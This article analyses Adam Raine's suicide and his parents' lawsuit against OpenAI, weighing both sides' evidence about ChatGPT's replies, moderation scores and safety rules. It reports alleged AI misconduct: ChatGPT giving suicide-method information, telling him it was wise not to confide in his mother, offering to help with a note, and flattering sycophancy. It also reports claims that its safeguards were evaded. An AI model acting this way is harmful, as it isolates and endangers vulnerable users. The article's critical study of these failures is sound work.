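# Adam Raine's death and the Raine v. OpenAI lawsuit

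## Adam Raine's conversations with ChatGPT and his death, September 2024 to April 2025

Adam Raine was a 16-year-old high-school student from Orange County, California, who died by suicide on 11 April 2025. He had been talking with ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, for about seven months, at first about schoolwork and later about wanting to die. On 26 August 2025 his parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco Superior Court. They allege that ChatGPT gave their son information about methods of suicide, encouraged him, and steered him away from people who might have helped. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death.

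No court has yet ruled on the facts. The case is now one of 33 lawsuits grouped before one judge. According to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026), the two sides still disagree over whether the law should treat ChatGPT as a product or a service.

People in crisis can call or text 988 in the United States, or a local crisis line elsewhere.

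Adam was the third of four children. In Tech Justice Law Project's *From Homework Help to Suicide Planning* (2025), a press statement, the family's lawyers say he played basketball, read avidly and was considering a career in medicine. According to press accounts, in his last year he lost his place on the school basketball team, and a chronic illness moved him from the classroom to online lessons. Suicide seldom has a single cause, and both sides' court filings describe distress that began long before the spring of 2025.

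His parents found the conversations when they searched his devices after his death. Matthew Raine had thought of ChatGPT as a study aid. A press report in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms linked to AI, describes him sitting in his office for hours, reading what his son had written. Much of it was unrelated to death. Adam talked about politics, philosophy, girls and family drama, and sent photographs of pages from the books he was reading. In September 2025 Matthew Raine (2025) told a Senate hearing that ChatGPT had "radically shifted his behavior and thinking in a matter of months". This was his judgement in hindsight, and it is the point OpenAI disputes most directly.

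### The chatbot Adam was using

Adam's ChatGPT conversations used GPT-4o, a language model that OpenAI released in May 2024 and that handles images and sound as well as text. A language model is trained on a large amount of text to produce a likely continuation of whatever it receives. OpenAI then trains it further to give answers that people approve of. The model processes the conversation so far each time it replies, so a long exchange can develop its own tone.

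The parents' case relies partly on GPT-4o's memory feature, which saves details about a user and draws on them in later conversations. OpenAI offered it so that users would not have to explain the same things twice. In their original complaint, *Complaint, Raine v. OpenAI* (2025), the parents allege that OpenAI switched memory on by default, that Adam left it on, and that it stored his age and a great deal about his beliefs and tastes. They argue that replies built on this material gave him the illusion of a confidant who knew him better than any person could, and that the system held enough of his history to recognise an emergency.

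The other feature is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with and flatter the user even when that does harm. It arises because companies train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their answers, and people tend to rate agreement highly. The parents allege that OpenAI engineered GPT-4o to flatter, and they quote OpenAI's admission that the model had "skewed toward responses that were overly supportive but disingenuous". But OpenAI wrote this about an update to GPT-4o that it released in late April 2025, after Adam's death, and withdrew within days. The admission shows that the company's training could produce a badly sycophantic model, but not how sycophantic the model was in March.

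### From schoolwork to the last night

Nearly everything the public knows about the conversations comes from the original complaint, where the family's lawyers chose what to quote. The Independent reported in August 2025 that OpenAI had confirmed the published messages were accurate but objected that they lacked the full context.

In September 2024 Adam asked ChatGPT about geometry, chemical formulas, the Hundred Years' War and Spanish verbs. He also asked which universities were hard to get into, what the weather was like on campus, and whether a biochemistry degree could lead to medicine. In October he went over California's rules for teenage drivers. By November he was also talking about music, jiu-jitsu and Japanese comics.

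Late that autumn he began to write about himself. He described loneliness, boredom, anxiety and a lack of feeling that puzzled him, and said his dog and his grandmother had both died recently. ChatGPT explained emotional numbness and offered to help him think of ways to remember the dog and his grandmother. When he wrote that life had no meaning, he added that he lived for his family and wanted to see how their lives would unfold. His parents fault ChatGPT for continuing these conversations when it could have referred him to a professional. Most of the replies seem ordinary, even kind, without hindsight, and the parents' objection depends heavily on what happened later.

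In December he told ChatGPT that he had thoughts of suicide. In the part of the reply that his parents quote, ChatGPT assured him that he was not alone and had nothing to be ashamed of, then treated the thoughts as understandable. Nothing in the quoted part suggests that he talk to anyone.

Adam's parents allege that from January 2025 he asked ChatGPT for information about suicide methods and that it gave him this information, at greater length from March. They concede that it sometimes added crisis resources, which they call "perfunctory". When he asked on 10 March whether ChatGPT would consider him suicidal, it answered that he was describing suicidal ideation, the clinical term for persistent thoughts of suicide, and that the part of him that hesitated was "worth listening to". On another occasion, he wrote that he would act on his suicidal thoughts that night. ChatGPT gently suggested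 that he reach out for help, and the conversation continued.

His parents say he averaged 3.7 hours a day on ChatGPT in March. In their original complaint, they allege that he and GPT-4o came to exchange more than 650 messages a day. In the *First Amended Complaint, Raine v. OpenAI*, filed in October 2025, they allege that he went from a few dozen "chats" a day in January to more than 300 by April. The two figures roughly agree if a chat means one message and its reply, though the lawyers do not define the word. The parents also allege that OpenAI's software flagged hundreds of his messages for self-harm.

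Adam told ChatGPT of four suicide attempts, on 22, 24 and 27 March and on 4 April. The evidence for them in the original complaint is his messages and the photographs he sent. After he reported the attempt on 27 March, ChatGPT warned him that he was in danger and suggested medical attention. On 4 April it gave first-aid advice, turned to his low mood when he made light of his injuries, and suggested medical attention when he asked whether he needed it. His parents object that ChatGPT did not end the conversation or start any emergency procedure on these occasions. They also allege that it helped him hide signs of an attempt from his family, and that in early April it discussed his plans admiringly.

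The last conversation ran into the early hours of 11 April. Adam sent a photograph and asked a question that left little doubt that he meant to kill himself. According to his parents, ChatGPT answered with information about methods, said it knew what he was asking, and offered to talk about whatever lay behind the question. In the messages they quote from that night, it did not tell him to contact a crisis line or go to his parents. His mother found him dead a few hours later.

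### What ChatGPT wrote about telling his family

Adam's parents allege that ChatGPT discouraged him from confiding in his family, one of two allegations that have made the case widely known. They base this allegation mainly on two exchanges.

In their original complaint, Adam's parents say he wrote to ChatGPT that he was close only to it and his brother. ChatGPT replied that his brother had "only met the version of you you let him see", and described itself, by contrast, as a friend that had seen everything. The parents give no date for the exchange.

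On 27 March, a few hours after reporting the third attempt, Adam described a difficult talk with his mother about his mental health. ChatGPT replied that "for now" it was acceptable, even "honestly wise", not to tell her what he was feeling. Minutes later he wrote that he wanted to leave a sign of his plans where someone would find it and stop him. ChatGPT asked him not to, and proposed that their conversation be the first place where someone really saw him. It then offered to help him work out who in his life might be safest to talk to, or to keep the matter "just us".

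This is the most damaging material in the filing. A boy who had just reported a suicide attempt was saying that he wanted to be stopped, and ChatGPT's answer directed him away from the people in his house. OpenAI's general reply that the quotations need context is somewhat persuasive about the remark on his brother, which could have come up in a conversation about almost anything. It is harder to imagine a context that would justify the exchange of 27 March. The offer to think about whom he might talk to and the words "for now" soften it a little, but they don't amount to advice to tell someone that day.

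The parents describe the exchange as part of a pattern in which ChatGPT "systematically worked to isolate" their son. A handful of quotations from thousands of messages cannot establish a pattern, and "worked" implies a purpose that the program may not have had. A model with a strong tendency to agree with users could produce the same replies to a teenager who had just had a painful conversation with his mother.

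### The offer to help with a note

The parents' other well-known allegation is that ChatGPT offered to help Adam write a suicide note. The exchange they reproduce contains only the offer, and they do not quote any note written by ChatGPT, though people often exaggerate the allegation when they retell it.

Adam had written that he did not want his parents to think they had done something wrong. ChatGPT suggested that he write them a letter explaining that it was not their failure, and continued, "If you want, I'll help you with it." As an alternative, it offered to keep him company while he wrote. The original complaint's opening summary describes this as an offer "to write the first draft of Adam's suicide note", which goes further than the quoted words. Adam had also said in an earlier message that he was going to write a letter. The reply was still unsafe, because it treated a plan to die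 as a writing task when the boy had reported four attempts in the previous three weeks.

The original complaint also gives two dates for the exchange. Its opening summary places it five days before Adam's death, which would be 6 April, but its detailed chronology places it in the early morning of 10 April, the day before he died. The parents kept the five-day version in the opening of the amended complaint two months later. The discrepancy may be only a drafting error, and the time stamps in the transcripts should settle it. The date matters somewhat because it shows how close to his death the offer was made.

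### OpenAI's account of the same conversations

OpenAI filed its answer to the lawsuit on 25 November 2025. Its central factual claim is that ChatGPT directed Adam to "crisis resources and trusted individuals" more than 100 times, according to MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025). Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) reports that, according to OpenAI, Adam told ChatGPT he had shown significant risk factors for self-harm, including recurring suicidal thoughts, for several years before he first used it. OpenAI says he also told ChatGPT that he had obtained information about suicide from other sources, including another AI service.

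The parents' own filing supports the claim about his history. In the message about not wanting his parents to blame themselves, Adam wrote that he had been suicidal since he was about 11. The two sides do not really dispute that his suicidal thoughts came first, but they disagree about what ChatGPT added to them. His long history of such thoughts makes other causes more plausible, but it also made him the kind of user for whom a bad reply is most dangerous.

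OpenAI also says that in his last weeks Adam told ChatGPT he had repeatedly reached out to people, including people he trusted, and that they had ignored him. This is OpenAI's summary of what a boy in crisis typed, and the people concerned may remember those weeks differently. The original complaint cites a similar message from 24 March, in which he wrote that he had tried, without saying anything, to get his mother to notice that something was wrong. Two days earlier, he had told ChatGPT that it alone knew of his suicide attempts. Adam may have given hints that nobody could understand, which would fit both messages.

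OpenAI also maintains that Adam evaded ChatGPT's safeguards. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Court Filing Cites Adam Raine's ChatGPT Rule Violations* notes that the company's rules for users forbid this. His parents allege that ChatGPT's own replies had shown him how to do it.

Outsiders cannot check most of this, because OpenAI gave the chat transcripts to the court under seal, so only the judge and the parties can read them. In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), the company said it wanted to limit how much sensitive material it made public and complained that the parents had quoted "selective portions" of the chats, though OpenAI's answer is also selective. On 17 December 2025 the company added that the family had chosen to keep only part of the transcripts sealed, and that it would follow the court's decision on what to release. Washington Post reporters, whom Currier (2025)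 quotes on an ethics blog, wrote that month that the full conversations were still not public. They had worked from an analysis of Adam's account that the family's lawyers gave them.

Storyboard18's *Lawsuit says ChatGPT flagged suicide risk but repeatedly mentioned hanging* reports that, by that analysis, ChatGPT referred Adam to a crisis line 74 times between December and April. OpenAI's figure of "more than 100" is probably higher because it also includes suggestions that he talk to someone he trusted. Over the same months, the lawyers say, ChatGPT mentioned one particular method 243 times, far more often than Adam did. The count is crude because it would include any sentence warning him against the method.

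ChatGPT could refer Adam to help often and still give him harmful replies. On 27 March it told him that he was in danger and suggested medical attention, but a few hours later it told him that it was wise not to open up to his mother. Counting only referrals would make that day look like a success. In a report carried by the AI Incident Database, Bradley Stein, a child psychiatrist who has studied how chatbots judge responses to suicidal thoughts, said of chatbots generally that they can be "an incredible resource for kids" but are "really stupid" at recognising when to pass a problem to someone with more expertise. Whether this applies to Adam's case depends on what ChatGPT wrote after each of the hundred-odd referrals, which is in the transcripts.

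## The August 2025 complaint and the claim that GPT-4o was rushed

Matthew and Maria Raine sued for their own loss and, as California law allows, brought the claims their son could have brought had he lived. In their original complaint, *Raine v. OpenAI* (2025), they sued three OpenAI companies: the nonprofit parent, the for-profit subsidiary that developed and sold ChatGPT, and a holding company that owns the technology. They also sued Altman, ten unidentified employees and ten unidentified investors, and they accuse all of them of a part in releasing GPT-4o too early.

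Adam's parents allege that OpenAI rushed a dangerous product, GPT-4o, to market to beat Google, and that the company's software then recorded signs of his decline for months while nobody acted.

### The seven claims

In four of their claims, the parents argue that ChatGPT is a faulty product. They allege a design defect and a failure to warn, each under both strict liability and negligence. Under strict liability, a maker must pay for harm that a defective product causes, even if the maker took reasonable care. To win on negligence, the parents must also prove that OpenAI was careless.

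California has two tests for a design defect, and the parents say GPT-4o fails both. Under the consumer-expectations test, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when used in an intended or reasonably foreseeable way. The parents argue that nobody would expect a chatbot to become a teenager's confidant and then give him information about suicide methods during a crisis. If they prove those facts, OpenAI's best answer is probably that Adam's use was unforeseeable because he broke its rules. The parents quote Altman's remark that teenagers use ChatGPT "as a therapist, a life coach" and that "we haven't figured that out yet". They give no date for the remark there, so it may not show what OpenAI could foresee before April 2025.

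Under the risk-benefit test, a design is defective if its inherent danger outweighs its benefits. Much depends on what counts as the design. OpenAI could show large benefits for ChatGPT as a whole, so the parents object to specific design choices. They say that nothing automatically ended conversations about self-harm, that OpenAI gave the model contradictory instructions, and that it built features to keep people talking. OpenAI disputes the last point. The Los Angeles Times (2025) reported its statement that it aims to be helpful and not to hold people's attention. Letting a suicidal user keep talking has a benefit, since he may have nobody else awake to talk to, but it is much harder to name a benefit of answering his questions about methods.

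In the failure-to-warn claims, the parents say OpenAI knew or could have known about the risk of emotional dependence and the limits of its safety features, but did not warn users. They say a warning would have let them supervise Adam's use or stop it. This is plausible because Adam's father thought ChatGPT was a study aid, but the parents might not have seen a warning that appeared on Adam's screen.

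The parents bring their fifth claim, under California's Unfair Competition Law, against the companies but not Altman. The law forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the parents allege all three. They call OpenAI's conduct unlawful because California makes it a crime to deliberately aid, advise or encourage a suicide, and because ChatGPT in effect practised psychotherapy without a licence. They call it unfair because state policy generally requires a parent's involvement in a minor's mental health treatment, and fraudulent because OpenAI marketed GPT-4o as safe. The criminal-law argument has a gap, because the crime requires a deliberate act and the parents attribute the knowledge behind that act to GPT-4o itself, while a court would presumably look for it in a person or a company.

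The sixth claim, wrongful death, covers the parents' own loss. The seventh, a survival action, carries forward the claims Adam himself would have had, including for his suffering before he died, and adds no new accusations.

### Damages and the eight measures

The parents do not ask for a specific sum. They want compensation for Adam's pain and financial losses on his claims, and for the loss of his company and support and the cost of his funeral on their own. They also want his ChatGPT subscription fees refunded, plus interest and legal costs.

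The Raines also seek punitive damages, alleging that OpenAI acted with "conscious disregard" for the safety of young users. Ostrovsky (2025) reported in TIME that their lawyers later said the amended complaint changed the theory from reckless indifference to intentional misconduct, which could raise the award.

The parents also want an injunction, a court order that would make OpenAI do eight things:

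1. verify the age of ChatGPT users;
2. require parental consent for minors and give parents controls;
3. end a conversation automatically when it turns to methods of self-harm or suicide;
4. tell parents when a minor expresses suicidal thoughts;
5. build in refusals of questions about methods that users cannot get around;
6. display clear warnings about psychological dependence;
7. stop marketing ChatGPT to minors without safety disclosures;
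8. submit to quarterly audits by an independent monitor.

The parents make another demand under the unfair-competition claim that is not in this final list. *Breaking Down the Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (Hendrix, 2025) notes that they want OpenAI to delete models and training data built from conversations with Adam and other minors "obtained without appropriate safeguards". Depending on how a court read it, this could be the most expensive demand, because it might cover any model that OpenAI trained on teenagers' chats.

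### What OpenAI's software could detect

The third and fourth measures would work only if OpenAI could tell when a user was in danger, and the parents say it could. According to them, a moderation classifier separate from GPT-4o estimated the probability that each message and image Adam sent contained self-harm content. They say it flagged 377 messages, 181 of them with scores above 50% and 23 above 90%.

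A classifier only produces a score, and someone has to choose what score triggers an action. Fewer than half of the flagged messages scored above 50%, so the threshold for flagging must have been below 50%.

| Cut-off for action | Messages caught | Share of the 377 | Messages missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any flag | 377 | 100% | 0 |
| Above 50% | 181 | 48% | 196 |
| Above 90% | 23 | 6% | 354 |

The strictest cut-off in the table, 90%, would have missed 94% of the flagged messages but still raised 23 alarms, and one could have been enough to bring in a human reviewer. The parents do not say when those 23 messages were sent. A first alarm in January would have given OpenAI three months to act, while a first alarm on 10 April would have left almost no time.

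The Raines say that the flags rose from two or three a week in December to more than 20 a week by April. Their total implies that the rise came early or that the weekly count went well above 20. If December produced about a dozen flags, the other 365 or so came in the fourteen weeks before Adam's death, an average of about 25 a week. This helps their case because it suggests that flags were frequent for a long period.

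A low cut-off also has a drawback that the parents do not discuss. ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, and a low cut-off may flag those who write about suicide in novels, school essays or questions about a friend. The parents cite OpenAI's documentation for an accuracy of "up to 99.8%" on self-harm content, but accuracy is a poor measure for anything rare. If one message in a thousand concerned self-harm, a classifier that never flagged anything would be 99.9% accurate.

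The photograph that Adam sent on his last night scored 0%, so no cut-off would have caught it. The parents present this as a failure of the software. It was, but it is hard to reconcile with their statement that the system had "every capability needed" to identify a user at high risk. Their argument about context is stronger. Adam had written about suicide for months, and in its reply that night ChatGPT acknowledged what he was asking, which the classifier had missed. A safeguard that took account of the whole conversation, rather than scoring each item separately, might have worked.

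### Who computed the scores

These scores support a stronger claim against OpenAI if its software produced them while Adam was typing, because the company would then have had a real-time record of the danger he was in. If the family's lawyers instead ran his saved chats through a classifier after his death, the scores show only what OpenAI could have known.

The parents assert that OpenAI's systems tracked the conversations "in real-time". Adam's father, Matthew Raine, told the Senate that OpenAI flags such messages internally but calls neither the parents nor the authorities. He also cited Altman's estimate that 1,500 people a week could be talking to ChatGPT about suicide before killing themselves. He said that OpenAI knows who these people are, but the estimate does not show that the company can identify them.

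The wording of the original complaint suggests that the lawyers computed at least some of the figures. The parents filed it before they could have obtained OpenAI's internal records through the lawsuit, and they made every allegation outside their own experience on "information and belief". They present the numbers as an "analysis" of what OpenAI's systems recorded, without saying who did it or when. They attribute the photograph's score to OpenAI's Moderation API, a classifier that OpenAI also offers to outside developers, so the lawyers, who had the chats, could have run it themselves. The parents also write that an analysis of patterns across whole conversations "would have revealed" warning signs, which implies that they do not know of OpenAI having done one.

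OpenAI probably ran similar software at the time, but its logs are not public. The *First Amended Complaint* repeats the figures two months later without making clear where they came from. OpenAI's internal records could resolve the question. If the lawyers computed the scores afterwards, the scores would still support the negligence claim, since the parents could argue that a company with a working detector should have used it, but they would be much weaker evidence of conscious disregard.

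### The comparison with copyrighted text

The parents argue that OpenAI had the means to stop dangerous conversations and "chose not to deploy them" for suicide. As evidence, they cite requests that ChatGPT does refuse. When a user asks for the full text of *Empire of AI*, Karen Hao's book about OpenAI, ChatGPT refuses on copyright grounds. It also refused when Adam asked for a picture of a famous public figure. The parents also cite a separate copyright case in June 2025, in which OpenAI explained that it trains its models to refuse certain requests.

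The parents say that ChatGPT will "stop the conversation" in such cases, but the examples show it refusing single requests, and its refusal of Adam's picture ended with an offer to help with something else. The parents have therefore not shown that OpenAI had a working feature for ending conversations and used it to protect publishers but not suicidal teenagers. A request for a named book is also easier to recognise than suicidal intent in a teenager's remarks over several months.

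The comparison works better for the information about methods. A direct question about a method is about as easy to recognise as a request for a book, and the parents note that OpenAI also described training its models to refuse instructions for making poison. If ChatGPT could reliably refuse to give those instructions, OpenAI has to explain why ChatGPT answered Adam. The refusals may have existed and failed, since the parents themselves say that OpenAI's Model Spec required ChatGPT to refuse requests about self-harm. A failed safeguard could still be a design defect, but it would not show that OpenAI chose to have no safeguard.

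### The launch of GPT-4o, step by step

The parents trace these failures to the spring of 2024. They allege that Altman learned Google would present a new model on 14 May, moved GPT-4o's release from later in the year to 13 May, and cut months of planned safety testing to one week. They say he personally overruled staff who asked for more time, and that OpenAI's leading safety researchers then left. Most of these allegations come from press reports, which support some of them much better than others.

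The claim about the date is well supported. *Before Mira Murati's surprise exit from OpenAI* (Kahn, Goldman and Hays, 2024), a Fortune article based on interviews with current and former employees and others familiar with the company, reported that OpenAI knew of Google's event and scheduled its own for the day before to take attention away from it. OpenAI told Fortune that only its own safety and readiness processes determine its release dates. The claim that OpenAI had planned to release GPT-4o later in the year has weaker support. The parents give no source for it, and neither the Fortune article nor the Washington Post's 2024 report on the testing mentions it.

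That Post report, which the Sun Journal reprinted, is the main source for the shortened tests. According to three anonymous people familiar with the matter, some members of the safety team felt pressured to rush a new testing procedure, and testers compressed the evaluations into one week despite complaints from employees. One of the three said OpenAI had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe. Kahn and colleagues reported that the tests took nine days, with staff working more than 20 hours a day. Neither report includes the claim that OpenAI had planned months of testing. The parents attribute their account of the shortened testing to unnamed "reports", and the Tech Justice Law Project has since repeated it in a press release about later lawsuits.

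The parents also quote the Post selectively. They cite a member of OpenAI's preparedness team, the group that ran these tests, who said the timing was "squeezed" and "not the best way to do it". The same person said a week was enough to complete the tests, and described practice runs in the weeks before and a plan to launch an earlier, already tested version if anything alarming turned up. The employees who were dismayed by the haste had expected the model to pass. OpenAI's spokesperson, Lindsey Held, told the Post that the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process" but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful.

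Fortune reported, citing a source, that a safety researcher found after the release that GPT-4o seemed to exceed OpenAI's own limit for persuasion, the ability to change people's views or get them to do things. OpenAI replied that the later tests were flawed and that its original rating of "medium" was right. The parents left the researcher's finding out of their account of the launch, although it would have helped them.

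The allegation that Altman personally overruled the safety staff has the least support. The Post reported complaints from employees and a launch date set by OpenAI's leaders, but described no decision by Altman. In the most detailed public account of the refusal, by Kahn and colleagues, the safety teams pleaded for more time with Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, and she told them that the timing could not be changed. The parents did not sue Murati by name. Altman may well have supported her answer, since he was her superior, and the same article says that he pushed for the early release of a different model, o1, later in 2024.

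### The resignations

The day after the launch, OpenAI announced that Ilya Sutskever, its co-founder and chief scientist, was leaving. The parents describe his departure as the start of an "immediate exodus". But Sutskever had voted to remove Altman as chief executive in November 2023, and according to the Post he had been absent from the company since Altman's return a few days later. In August 2025 the family's lawyers said they expected to submit evidence that he quit over GPT-4o, according to the Tech Justice Law Project. Without that evidence, his quarrel with Altman explains the departure at least as well as the launch does.

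Jan Leike resigned within days and wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". This fits the parents' account, but Leike worked on controlling future systems more capable than people, and part of his criticism was about computing power for that research. Fortune's *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (2024) reported that the company had promised his team a fifth of its computing power and, according to sources, never delivered it.

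The parents also quote William Saunders, a former research engineer who described "rushed and not very solid" safety work. They place his remarks "after the rushed launch". He did make them after the launch, but the Post reported that he had resigned in February 2024, three months before it. He was describing a habit at OpenAI and could not have seen the final tests of GPT-4o from inside the company.

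### Whether longer tests would have helped Adam

The week of tests that the Post described covered catastrophic risks, which OpenAI defined as incidents that could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage or severely harm or kill many people. The Post's examples were biological weapons and cyberattacks. A model that responds badly to one suicidal teenager falls outside that definition, so the preparedness team might not have tested conversations like Adam's even with more time.

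OpenAI's safety report on the model, the *GPT-4o System Card*, describes other testing that did cover self-harm. More than 100 outside testers (red teamers) tried to provoke bad behaviour from the model between early March and late June 2024. So the parents are wrong if they mean that all of GPT-4o's safety testing took place in one week. But some of this testing came after the launch, and the report's list of topics does not show whether anyone held a long conversation with the model while posing as a depressed 16-year-old.

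The parents also argue that OpenAI tested GPT-4o mostly with single questions, when the danger lay in long conversations. This argument is better than the one about haste because it identifies a test that could have exposed the problem. It also does not depend on the launch date, since a company can choose the wrong test even with plenty of time.

The timing further weakens the launch allegation. Adam began using ChatGPT about four months after the release and died eleven months after it. The parents allege that GPT-4o was defective when it "left Defendants' exclusive control", which is how lawyers describe a faulty ladder or car. But ChatGPT runs on computers that OpenAI controls, so the company could change it at any time. Even if the rush let a defect through in May 2024, OpenAI had until the following spring to find and fix it, and its failure to do so matters more to the cause of Adam's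 death than the rushed launch.

The launch matters more to the case against Altman, whom the parents name personally in six of their seven claims. They base those claims mainly on allegations that he hastened the release and overruled the safety staff. They also quote an interview he gave on the day Adam died, in which he said OpenAI learns to make its systems safe by releasing them and getting feedback "while the stakes are relatively low". The quote shows his general approach but doesn't show what he knew about GPT-4o and suicidal users.

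According to Particle's *OpenAI Files Court Answer Denying ChatGPT Caused Teen’s Suicide*, Altman and OpenAI responded with a general denial, which disputes all the allegations at once. Mashable's *OpenAI denies responsibility for teen’s suicide death* (2025) reported an objection from the family's lead lawyer, Jay Edelson, that their answer did not address the claim that OpenAI released GPT-4o "without full testing". To hold Altman personally liable on this ground, the parents will probably need internal messages or testimony showing that he made the decision Fortune's sources attributed to Murati.

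## ChatGPT's rules on suicide before and after the lawsuit

The parents' *First Amended Complaint*, filed on 22 October 2025, makes a new central accusation: that OpenAI once required ChatGPT to refuse any discussion of suicide and deliberately removed this rule to keep people talking. This would be more damaging to OpenAI than a rushed launch, because it would mean the company chose to give up a safeguard it already had.

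The accusation is based on three documents in which OpenAI described how it wanted ChatGPT to behave: guidelines dated July 2022, the first Model Spec of 8 May 2024, and a revised Model Spec of 12 February 2025.

### What the three documents told ChatGPT to do

OpenAI released part of the 2022 guidelines in February 2023. *How should AI systems behave, and who should decide?* (2023), the OpenAI post that accompanied them, explains that the company wrote them for human reviewers, who rated possible answers so that the model could learn from the ratings. Fortune (2023) reported that OpenAI had updated the guidelines in December. They list several kinds of "inappropriate content" and tell reviewers that ChatGPT should refuse requests for it with a reply such as "I can't answer that". One kind is self-harm, which OpenAI defined as content that "promotes, encourages, or depicts" acts such as suicide.

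OpenAI's *Model Spec* (May 2024) separates requests for dangerous information from conversations with someone in distress. It includes a rule that the model "must not encourage or enable self-harm", and its sample answer to a question about methods refuses and turns to the user's difficulties. For mental health in general, it tells the model to let users feel "heard and understood", encourage them to seek support and give them crisis resources. It also says the model "should not change or quit the conversation".

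OpenAI (2025) kept both instructions in the much longer February 2025 version and ranked them. The ban on encouraging or enabling self-harm has "platform" authority, the highest level, which neither users nor outside developers can override. The mental health guidance has the lower "user" authority, so the ban takes precedence if the two conflict.

| Situation | July 2022 (published part) | May 2024 | February 2025 |
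|---|---|---|---|
| User asks about methods | Refuse, if the answer would promote, encourage or depict self-harm | Refuse and turn to the user's difficulties | Refuse, give crisis resources, offer to listen |
| User says they feel suicidal | No specific instruction | Listen, encourage support, give crisis resources | The same in more detail; urge immediate help if danger is imminent |
| Leaving the conversation | No specific instruction | "Should not change or quit" | "Never change or quit" |

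### Whether OpenAI removed a refusal rule

The parents say that the 2022 guidelines required ChatGPT to "categorically refuse any discussion of suicide or self-harm". The text is narrower: it covers requests for certain content, and a teenager who writes that he feels suicidal has not requested any. The broadest word in the definition of that content, "depicts", would probably cover a description of methods, so the guidelines do support the parents on the questions that matter most to their case. But OpenAI published only the part of the guidelines on political and controversial topics, and reviewers may have had other instructions about users in distress.

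OpenAI's later account also conflicts with the claim that ChatGPT's rule on suicide was flat refusal until May 2024. *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), which OpenAI posted on the day the parents sued, says that since early 2023 the company had trained its models to withhold self-harm instructions and "shift into supportive, empathic language". OpenAI had an obvious interest in saying so that day, but saved conversations from 2023 could show whether it is true.

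The parents partly contradict themselves about May 2024. In their account of the launch, they write that the Model Spec "commanded ChatGPT to refuse self-harm requests", but a few pages later they say it eliminated the refusal rule. Both statements can be true only if the eliminated rule was about discussing suicide, since the ban on giving out dangerous information remained. The parents also quote the instruction not to "change or quit the conversation" but omit the next sentence, which refers the model back to that ban.

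The parents allege that OpenAI removed suicide and self-harm from its list of "disallowed content" in February 2025. Self-harm is missing from the list, but the list was new, so there was no earlier version to remove it from. The self-harm ban appears under a milder heading, "Take extra care in risky situations", and has the same authority as the ban on reproducing copyrighted text. The parents acknowledge the ban and argue that OpenAI knew it did not work. This is a better argument than the one about headings because it concerns what ChatGPT did.

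The documents give some support to the idea that OpenAI paid too little attention to suicide. OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024) lists six rules, including ones on copyright and privacy, but none on self-harm. The evidence that OpenAI changed its rules to increase engagement is weaker. The Decoder reports that a leaked OpenAI strategy paper from January 2025 described "interactions with real people" as competition for ChatGPT. This suggests OpenAI wanted a large place in people's lives, but it doesn't connect that ambition to the rules on suicide.

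### From written rules to ChatGPT's replies

Trainers use the Model Spec as a guide when they judge a language model's answers, and the model learns imperfectly from their judgements. The parents write that OpenAI "reprogrammed" ChatGPT with each new document, but a language model does not run the Model Spec as code. In May 2024 OpenAI wrote that it had "not yet used the Model Spec in its current form", although parts of the document came from older training documents. GPT-4o came out five days later, so OpenAI could not have trained the launch version on that exact text. The February 2025 version says that the models in use "do not yet fully reflect" the Model Spec.

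So a new Model Spec does not show that ChatGPT's behaviour changed on the day OpenAI published it, and OpenAI can't defend itself merely by pointing to the ban. If the parents' quotations are accurate, ChatGPT broke the February 2025 rules repeatedly, including when it offered to help with a suicide note and when it claimed to know Adam better than his brother did. That claim broke the rules because OpenAI had told the model not to pretend to know what a user was going through.

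The parents argue that the replies followed a three-step pattern from the February text: acknowledge the feeling, reassure the user, and keep the conversation going. The replies do resemble that pattern. A model could learn a warm, accepting style in training but learn the limits on that style less reliably, particularly if it already tended to agree with users. This would be a failure of training rather than the removal of a rule, but a court could still find it a design defect.

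The parents also blame an instruction in the May 2024 version to "assume best intentions". They say OpenAI told ChatGPT to refuse requests about suicide but forbade it to ask whether a request was about suicide. In that version, "assume best intentions" is a default that gives way to the rules, and another default is to ask questions when a request is markedly unclear. The parents' point fits the February 2025 version better, where a comment on a sample question about a bomb says that the model shouldn't ask questions to decide whether to refuse. If trainers applied this to suicide, it could have made ChatGPT less likely to ask a user directly whether he was in danger.

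But the instruction to assume best intentions doesn't explain ChatGPT's response on Adam's last night. His parents say the instruction "overrode every safety protocol" when he sent the photograph, but ChatGPT would not have replied that it knew what he was asking if it had assumed his purpose was innocent.

### The dates and the rise in Adam's use

The parents date the removal of the refusal rule to May 2024 in their account of the facts and to February 2025 in their design-defect claim. If OpenAI dropped the rule in May 2024, Adam never used a version that had it, and the change can't explain why his use rose sharply in spring 2025. If OpenAI dropped it in February 2025, the timing fits the rise better, but the parents also allege that ChatGPT was already giving him information about suicide methods that January.

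According to his parents, his daily use more than tripled between December and March, and his messages containing self-harm language increased tenfold. The February change may have contributed, as may his worsening distress, his move to online lessons, and a memory feature that had more to draw on each week. It is impossible to tell from one person's use how much each of these contributed.

Comparing many users before and after each change would be much more informative. The parents allege, on information and belief, that OpenAI's internal data showed a sharp rise in conversations about mental health crises after May 2024. If OpenAI has such data, the parents can ask for it in the lawsuit, but they would still have to separate the effect of a change in ChatGPT's behaviour from the effect of growth in its number of users.

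### Staying in the conversation or handing over to a person

Suicide-prevention training generally teaches people to ask directly about suicidal thoughts, listen without judgement, and stay with the person until other help arrives. Someone who discloses such thoughts for the first time and is told "I can't answer that" may feel rejected and not try again. The February 2025 Model Spec reflects this concern. Its examples of bad answers include changing the subject, and telling the user to find a therapist while barely acknowledging what they have said.

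The published part of the 2022 guidelines contains no instruction for ChatGPT to mention a crisis line. If OpenAI had applied its refusal rule to all talk of suicide, as the parents say it did, ChatGPT might have responded with only a refusal when Adam first disclosed his suicidal thoughts in December. The rule might also have kept ChatGPT from giving him information about methods in the following months.

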